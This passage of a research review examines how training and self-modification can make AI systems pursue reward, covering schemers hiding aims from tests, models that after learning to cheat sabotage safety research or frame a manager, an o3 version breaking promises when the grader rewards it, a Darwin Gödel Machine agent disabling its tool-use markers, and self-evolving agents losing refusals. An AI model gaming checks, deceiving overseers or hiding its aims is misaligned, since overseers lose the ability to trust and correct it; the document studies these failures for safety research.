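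The model also shows why training usually favours some other motivation over the one developers intended. Suppose one problem in ten has a faulty test. On that problem, an agent with the intended motivation writes a correct program, fails the faulty test and reports it. It passes 90 percent of the problem's tests and gets 0.6 from the reward model, for a total of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. An agent that pursues reward passes every test, including the faulty one, and gets 0.8 from the reward model because it describes its work more confidently, for a total of 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. The two agents do equally well on the other nine problems, so the average advantage of pursuing reward is only 0.03. In the simple model of reinforcement learning used for shortcuts above, with a step size of 1, 300 updates multiply the odds of the rewarded behaviour by e⁹, or about 8,100. A motivation that began with a thousandth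 of the influence would end with 89 percent.

Developers can remove this advantage by repairing the test. They can also tell the agent to satisfy every test, even a faulty one. An obedient agent would then earn as much reward as one that pursues it.

### Reward, distant aims and narrow habits

Mallen and Shlegeris describe several different motivations that would all do as well as possible in training. Fitness-seekers pursue whatever causes their own behaviour to be selected, or something very close to it. The best-known example is a system that pursues reward, but *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that others are just as plausible. One system might care only about the reward that follows its current action, the sort of narrow interest MONA would favour. Another might aim to remain in use after release, even if that meant getting less reward.

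*Schemers* have a distant aim, such as long-term power, and perform well in training because they must remain in use to achieve it. Other systems may have narrow habits, such as flattering users in conversation and storing answers in programming tasks, that together happen to cover everything training rewards.

All of these could behave identically in training. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests telling some of them apart with an *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. The system can work out that if it accepts, the developers probably won't release it.

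| What the system pursues | Why training would favour it | Likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training strengthens what earns reward | Accepts |
| Remaining in use | This usually requires a high score | Refuses |
| Long-term power | It must remain in use to gain power | Probably refuses |
| A mixture of habits | Each habit earned reward on some tasks | Depends on the habits |
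| What developers intended | The reward mostly matches their intentions | Refuses |

A test that makes an honest offer can catch a system that pursues reward, if the system believes the offer. It cannot distinguish a well-behaved system from one that behaves well in order to remain in use, which makes repeated testing risky. Suppose 100 training runs produce 50 systems with the intended motivation, 40 that pursue reward and 10 that hide their aims, and developers discard 36 of the reward-seekers after testing. The share of systems with unintended aims falls from 50 to 22 percent, but 10 of the remaining 14 such systems hide their aims, up from 10 of 50. Redwood Research warns that training a system directly against such tests could be worse, because the system might learn to distrust the offer.

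Training could produce a mixture of habits, a system that pursues reward itself, or a schemer, which pursues reward only to serve a more distant aim. Habits do badly on a new kind of task that none of them fits, and if the system can guess what the grader checks, training strengthens the guessing. A few habits may be enough, though, if developers use only a few kinds of reward. A schemer has to reason that reward is worth pursuing only while it serves the distant aim. Training never gives it a reason to stop pursuing reward, so it might lose that step and simply pursue reward. The argument for schemers is that there are vastly more distant aims than aims close to reward, and almost any of them would lead a capable system to perform well.

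Critics replied that one can learn little from counting possible aims without knowing which networks training tends to find. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that such prior tendencies matter, and do not expect real systems to have the motivations that training favours most. Pretraining gives a model many habits before it receives any reward, and many models seem to finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward. The order of events may also matter, because a system caught at a crude hack early in training may never explore a subtle one that would have succeeded.

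Another objection is that developers also shape a model's character directly. Anthropic trains its models on text about the character it wants them to have, and OpenAI teaches its models a written specification. One critic thought that the causal graph described these methods poorly and that they were the most promising ones available. The reply was that any process that selects behaviour can be added to the graph. That is true, but with these methods added, the graph predicts little until someone knows how strongly each one affects behaviour.

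The model's most serious omission is reflection. A capable system may think about its aims and change them, or pass them to other copies through shared memory. Mallen has since acknowledged that this could be the main influence on what AI systems pursue. The model is therefore most useful for systems whose motivations still come mainly from training.

### Misconduct that training did not reward

Training can also change behaviour that it never scored. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether learning to cheat on programming tests has this effect.

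Researchers told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through training on invented articles that described them. One method ends the program before any test can fail. Another returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where these tricks worked, and examined its behaviour in other situations. After it learned to cheat, the model also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

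This resembles what breeders call a correlated response. Nobody rewarded sabotage, but the text that models learn from presumably associates cheating with other misconduct, so strengthening one may strengthen the other. The association apparently depends on whether the cheating is forbidden. When the researchers told the model during training that the hack was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, it still learned to cheat, but this led to much less of the other misconduct. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, preventing the hacks and giving the model varied safety training also worked.

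Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one test, the model acts as a trading assistant and receives information that its firm will expand the AI's role if one more human manager breaks the rules. The model can then invent a violation. A model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to cheat framed the manager 65 percent of the time in one run and 39 percent in another. Across all the tests, its misconduct rate averaged only 13 percent in the first run and 10 percent in the second.

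Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, to separate the effect of cheating from that of reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model that cheated behaved significantly worse than its counterpart trained without the hacks. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because the version trained without the hacks had also got slightly worse. Some models learned to cheat with little or no increase in misconduct. Giving models permission to cheat did not clearly help, and the worst results in two of the tests came from runs that used it. But that comparison used a single small model, with one run for each wording.

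Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a result much closer to Anthropic's. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong and could be passed only by cheating. Five runs in which the instructions did not call the hack acceptable ended between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined misconduct score from 0 to 1. Runs in which the instructions did call it acceptable ended with scores close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

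Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission to cheat before it learned to, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents, so a model's statements about cheating are a poor guide to what it will learn from cheating. Similar documents did work when they linked cheating to an unrelated trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The researchers conclude that such training can create a new association but, at this scale, could not override an existing one.

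These experiments are good evidence that selecting on a proxy can change a system's conduct well beyond the task, though how reliably it does so remains uncertain. They are weaker evidence that the systems pursue reward itself. Framing the manager earned no reward in training, and a general shift towards bad character would explain it at least as well as pursuit of reward. A goal of gaining influence would also explain it, because framing the manager expands the AI's role.

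### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A better test for reward-seeking is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at the research organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

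gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap. The researchers first tried changing models' beliefs about one party at a time, but models tended to assume that the other parties agreed, so the researchers made the parties disagree explicitly. They checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

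They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of training, all without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to the documents in general.

The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

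| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. The difference was 78 percentage points, which a fixed habit of keeping or breaking promises would not produce. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

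Learning to cheat had a related effect. On one feature of coding style, the average gap was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points for a version that another organisation had trained until it cheated on tests. For a similar pair based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models had apparently become more responsive to graders in general.

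This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that reward produces only habits. But it comes from one training run of one family of models, and the increase was smaller and less certain on more realistic programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also count as reward-seeking any behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader, so their test cannot distinguish a system that values reward for its own sake (a fitness-seeker) from one that values it as a means to something else (a schemer).

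### Reflexes in everyday use

These results don't rule out a version of Turner's objection. The LessWrong post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that the faults people see in daily use look like reflexes. For example, a model may keep exaggerating its success to a user who plainly dislikes the exaggeration, even after acknowledging the dislike. A system trying to please anyone would be expected to change its behaviour.

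A critic replied by citing Højmark and colleagues' results. The post's author already accepted that models adapt to what they think the grader wants, but maintained that their behaviour depends on context. Both positions could be right, because a model might pursue reward on tasks that resemble its training and fall back on habits elsewhere. OpenAI has reported that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight as training progressed, but it observed this in alignment tests, capability tests and games, which all resemble graded tasks more than ordinary conversation does.

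### Work that nobody can check

If models pursue reward, they should work hard only where someone might check. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the result "Potemkin work", after the fake villages of Russian legend, and expects it to harm safety research more than capabilities research. Researchers can soon see whether a capability experiment raised a benchmark score, but a flaw in a convincing plan for controlling a future system can go unnoticed for years. The essay describes its analysis as speculative.

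It offers two other explanations for work that looks better than it is. A model may lack skill at tasks for which training gave it no feedback, or it may not be trying very hard. The poor documentation METR found in code that passed its tests fits all of these explanations.

Telling a model that an expert will grade its documentation could help show whether it documents poorly because it lacks skill or because it is pursuing the grade. If the documentation improves sharply, lack of skill was not the main problem. But a model that follows instructions would also improve, because it would learn that documentation matters. A better experiment would tell one copy that users want good documentation but the grader ignores it, and tell another that the grader rewards good documentation but users don't want it. Højmark and colleagues' method could do this, but they found that models recalled the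 implanted beliefs less reliably in more complex settings, where work is hardest to check.

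## Self-modifying systems and their own evaluators

When developers train a model, they set the reward and an algorithm changes the model. A self-modifying system makes some of the changes itself, for example by rewriting its own code, instructions or stored notes, and the versions that score well survive. Each version builds on earlier changes, so a flaw that raises the score can pass to every descendant. The system may also be able to reach the code or records that determine its score. The rounds can be fast, too. One system described below tried 99 rewrites of an agent in eight days, or about one every two hours. At that rate, if a rewrite's effect on the goal took a month to appear, the system would have tried about 370 more by then.

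### Eurisko and heuristic H59

The problem dates back at least to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built to discover new concepts and *heuristics* (rules of thumb for deciding what to try next). *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program's work on mathematics, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so one heuristic could modify another.

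Each item in Eurisko had a Worth, a number from 0 to about 1,000 that served as a proxy for usefulness. If the program spent time on an item and nothing came of it, the item's Worth fell. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred to run rules with a higher Worth.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat was excited but could not see what it was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

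Suppose a program's heuristics produce 100 valuable conjectures, and a good heuristic helped to find five of them. The good heuristic gets credit for five, while a rule like H59 gets credit for all 100 without having found any. Such a rule collects more credit as the other heuristics improve. Some Italian professors seem to have gained papers in a similar way during the national research assessment, but they needed colleagues willing to add their names. H59 gained credit without a colleague's help or any intention, because it happened to write in a place that the score depended on, and the score counted credit whether or not the rule had been useful.

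H59 was hard to stop because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He settled on a small core of code that the rest of the system could not change.

Another faulty heuristic was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It needed no fix, because it was one of the first that Eurisko chose to eliminate. A flaw that harms its own heuristic tends to disappear, but H59's flaw raised H59's score.

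Lenat also checked the program's results himself during the war game. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. Eurisko's fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit. Many of its designs exploited loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. This would not have helped a real navy, but it served Lenat's goal of winning the tournament.

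### Whether a capable agent would protect its goals

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses H59 and a broader failure called a *subgoal stomp*. A supergoal is a system's ultimate aim, and a subgoal is something it pursues only as a means to that aim. In a subgoal stomp, the system pursues the subgoal at the supergoal's expense. In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone, including the person who wanted the proof.

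In a self-modifying system, a subgoal could displace the supergoal it was meant to serve because the system looks only a short way ahead and the harm to the supergoal is distant. This could also happen because the designers gave the system their own subgoal as its supergoal. A university makes the second mistake when it hires by paper count and treats the count as the whole purpose of hiring.

Yudkowsky expected a capable system to avoid the first mistake because it would judge every action, including changes to itself, by the likely effect on its supergoal. Suppose it estimates that a subgoal has a 90 percent chance of helping. Changing that estimate to 100 percent in its memory would make it work harder on the subgoal, but would take effort from other things that serve the supergoal better. If the system looks far enough ahead, it will leave the estimate alone. It will also keep its supergoal,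 because a future version with a different aim would do less to achieve the current one. Yudkowsky thought that Lenat's protected core would probably work for any young system but not in the long term, because a mature system would have to want to keep its goals.

This reply is convincing for the agent it describes, which already represents the right goal, can foresee what each change will do to it, and makes the choice itself. Eurisko met none of these conditions. Worth was its only general measure of usefulness, its heuristics rewrote one another without predicting the results, and H59 came out ahead in a comparison of numbers. Foresight is hard even for a program that tries to plan its changes. Lenat reports that Eurisko introduced bugs whenever it modified its own control code.

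The reply can also work against the designers if an agent's supergoal is already a proxy, because it gives the agent a reason to protect that proxy from correction. For instance, a fitness-seeker that aims at reward would expect less reward if its developers gave it another aim.

Selection among versions of a system operates regardless of what any version would choose. Yudkowsky recognised this for blind evolution. If a program copies an AI many times with random changes and keeps the best chess players, the AI will eventually lose any feature that does not help it win at chess, including concern for people. But Yudkowsky saw little use for evolving whole systems once an AI was intelligent enough to design its own improvements. In many of today's self-modifying agents, a language model designs each change with some care, but benchmark scores still determine which versions are developed further.

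*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a self-modifying system can get worse even if it accepts an update exactly when the update raises its benchmark score. The benchmark gives each task a time limit, while the true score counts the tasks the system would solve with unlimited time. Suppose a system can solve 100 tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update lets it solve one of them in time but leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 updates, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50 and the true score has fallen from 100 to 50. This happens without any cheating, and a test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. The proof shows only that such a sequence is possible, not how often real systems follow one.

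### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that controls its tools and working methods. The agent studies the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. The system then picks the next parent, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The language model and the rule for choosing parents never change.

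Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 percent. Much of this improvement was real. For example, the agent had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files. The best version also solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in a second benchmark that was not used to select it, compared with 14.2 percent for the original agent.

In a separate run, the researchers tried to stop the agent from sometimes claiming it had used a tool and making up the result. They detected this using special markers that the agent's code wrote in the log whenever it really used a tool. One version got a perfect score after only two modifications, but it had stopped recording the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This disabled the check without fixing the fault. Another version made real progress but scored 1.67 out of 2. Other things being equal, the rule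 for choosing parents would favour the version that had disabled the check.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agent, and such cases were more common when it was not hidden. Hiding or protecting an evaluator's code is still not enough if the evaluator depends on records that the system produces. The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in these agents, but they warn that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse over generations.

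Later systems have changed other parts of the loop. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the routine that proposes modifications can itself be modified. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), takes into account how well all of a version's descendants perform. This captures longer-term effects, but if the descendants' scores come from the same benchmark, it will still miss whatever the benchmark omits. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but the system promotes a new evaluator only if it passes a check against an outside standard.

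Changing the benchmark can help. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) studied agents that write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. With a benchmark that became harder as the agents improved, the success rate on separate test problems rose from 12.7 percent to 45.1 percent by the fifteenth generation. Agents selected on a fixed set of 76 problems did worse, because once they had mastered part of the set there was little left to select for. The rise was uneven even with the changing benchmark, because the system selected agents by the current benchmark rather than the separate test. Even when every proof is checked perfectly, the chosen problems can be an imperfect proxy for mathematical ability.

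### Agents that learn from their own successes

An agent can also change its behaviour without modifying its code. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and read them before similar ones. According to *TAME* (2026), such systems typically keep a strategy if the task's score was above some threshold. A strategy that succeeded through a shortcut passes this test as easily as a sound one, so the notes can gradually fill with shortcuts.

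*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise from an agent's own improvement process. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down useful strategies. It refused 99.4 percent of harmful programming requests without these notes and 54.4 percent with them. The underlying language model had not changed, and the notes came from ordinary programming work. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently, refusals rose only to 66.9 percent. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, so some of the drop in refusals may come from putting any long programming advice before a request.

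In another experiment, a search procedure rearranged an agent's steps to improve its scores on programming problems. The best arrangement wrote three answers and then combined or chose among them. With this arrangement, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. Drawing on three answers could explain nearly all of the fall. Suppose each answer has an independent 36.3 percent chance of being a refusal, and the last step always picks a full answer if there is one. The agent then refuses only if all three answers are refusals, which happens 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of the time. Shao and colleagues did find that the last step tended to pick more detailed answers, including more harmful ones.

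User ratings can mislead an agent too. In one study, researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading 2025 models repeated actions that had earned good feedback even though they harmed the user or the business. Without the records, none of the models did so. These percentages do not estimate how often this happens in real use, because the researchers wrote the records themselves.

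In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent built up its own record. It behaved well until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of drift, similarly warns that agents can draw overly broad lessons from user feedback even without an attacker.

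Some systems retrain the language model itself on problems that it sets and solves. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a second language model from outside the loop to review the problems, reasoning, answers and results. Its comments became part of the instructions for later rounds. The table shows how often four of the six models tested resisted copying a harmful shortcut from past records, on a test based on Shao and colleagues' work.

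| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed instructions added | With outside supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |

Resistance fell after self-training in five of the six models, and in all five the supervisor restored some or all of it. Occasional reviews gave most of the benefit of frequent ones, which is encouraging because audits may otherwise have to keep pace with copying. The supervisor's judgment is also a proxy, but its comments went into the instructions rather than the reward, so training did not directly select for the supervisor's approval.

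### AIDE² and hidden grades

The most hopeful result comes from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent. The agent improves other programs, such as machine-learning models or solutions to programming contests. It receives a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution, which AIDE² grades on private data. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its average private grade is higher. Every version has the same budget for each task, so none can raise its grade just by spending more.

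In an eight-day run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

Seven accepted rewrites look like a steady trend, but some could be luck. In *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026), 33 of 60 accepted changes across three runs of another system moved the score by less than twice the noise from testing the same version again. AIDE² accepts any grade that is the highest so far. If all 100 versions had been equally good and their grades had differed only by chance, the expected number of new highs after the first version would have been

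1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the number of acceptances is weak evidence of progress.

Tests not used for selection are much better evidence. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent improved on the original and matched or beat the human-built one. One benchmark involved weather forecasting, unlike any of the selection tasks. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so a higher grade did not always mean a better agent.

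Srikanth and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the *SpecBench* paper, measured reward hacking with that paper's kernel test, which checks whether speed-ups seen in isolation carry over to training a complete model. The rate of reward hacking was 55 percent for the original agent, 39 percent for the version from step 47 and 32 percent for the final version. The human-built agent's rate was also 39 percent. No part of the grade measured reward hacking on these tasks.

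The test had only 38 combinations of kernel and model, so these rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases, with 15 for the human-built agent. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is harder to attribute to chance, although the combinations are not fully independent. The fall may also partly reflect greater skill, because some cases the test counts as reward hacking may be harmless.

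Private grades may explain the fall in hacking. A trick that raises only the public score brings no advantage when AIDE² compares versions, so selection favours agents that look for solutions that generalise. The final agent's instructions do remind the language model that private data will determine the score and that it should prefer robust approaches. But Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites had reduced the hacking. A similar run that selected agents by their public scores would test this explanation directly.

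One lineage is enough to show that selection on a numerical grade doesn't have to make reward hacking worse, but not how often hacking will fall or whether it would keep falling over thousands of rewrites. The main run also tested only part of self-modification, because the human-built agent proposed all the rewrites instead of the improved agents. In a later experiment, the version from step 47 proposed them and reached an average grade of 0.780 over three runs, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent in the same role. The researchers call this comparison inconclusive.

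The agent's code could also affect its own evaluation. One task's private scoring script crashed on every test case if any case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The researchers point out that the patch repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But selection favours patches that raise the grade, so it would equally favour one that counted failures as passes. Someone has to inspect a patch to know whether it repairs the evaluation or exploits it.

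Private grades are still a proxy. AIDE² hid them from the agents that worked on the tasks, but used them to decide which rewrites to keep, and the agent that proposed new rewrites could read them. Over enough rounds, this favours versions that suit the particular tasks or had lucky results. The four outside benchmarks avoid that problem because they did not influence the run, but they too measure what a computer can score quickly. The grade did not penalise several problems that Srikanth and colleagues describe: the agents AIDE² produced are complex and hard to interpret, may contain parts that do nothing, and could be difficult to fit into a real product.
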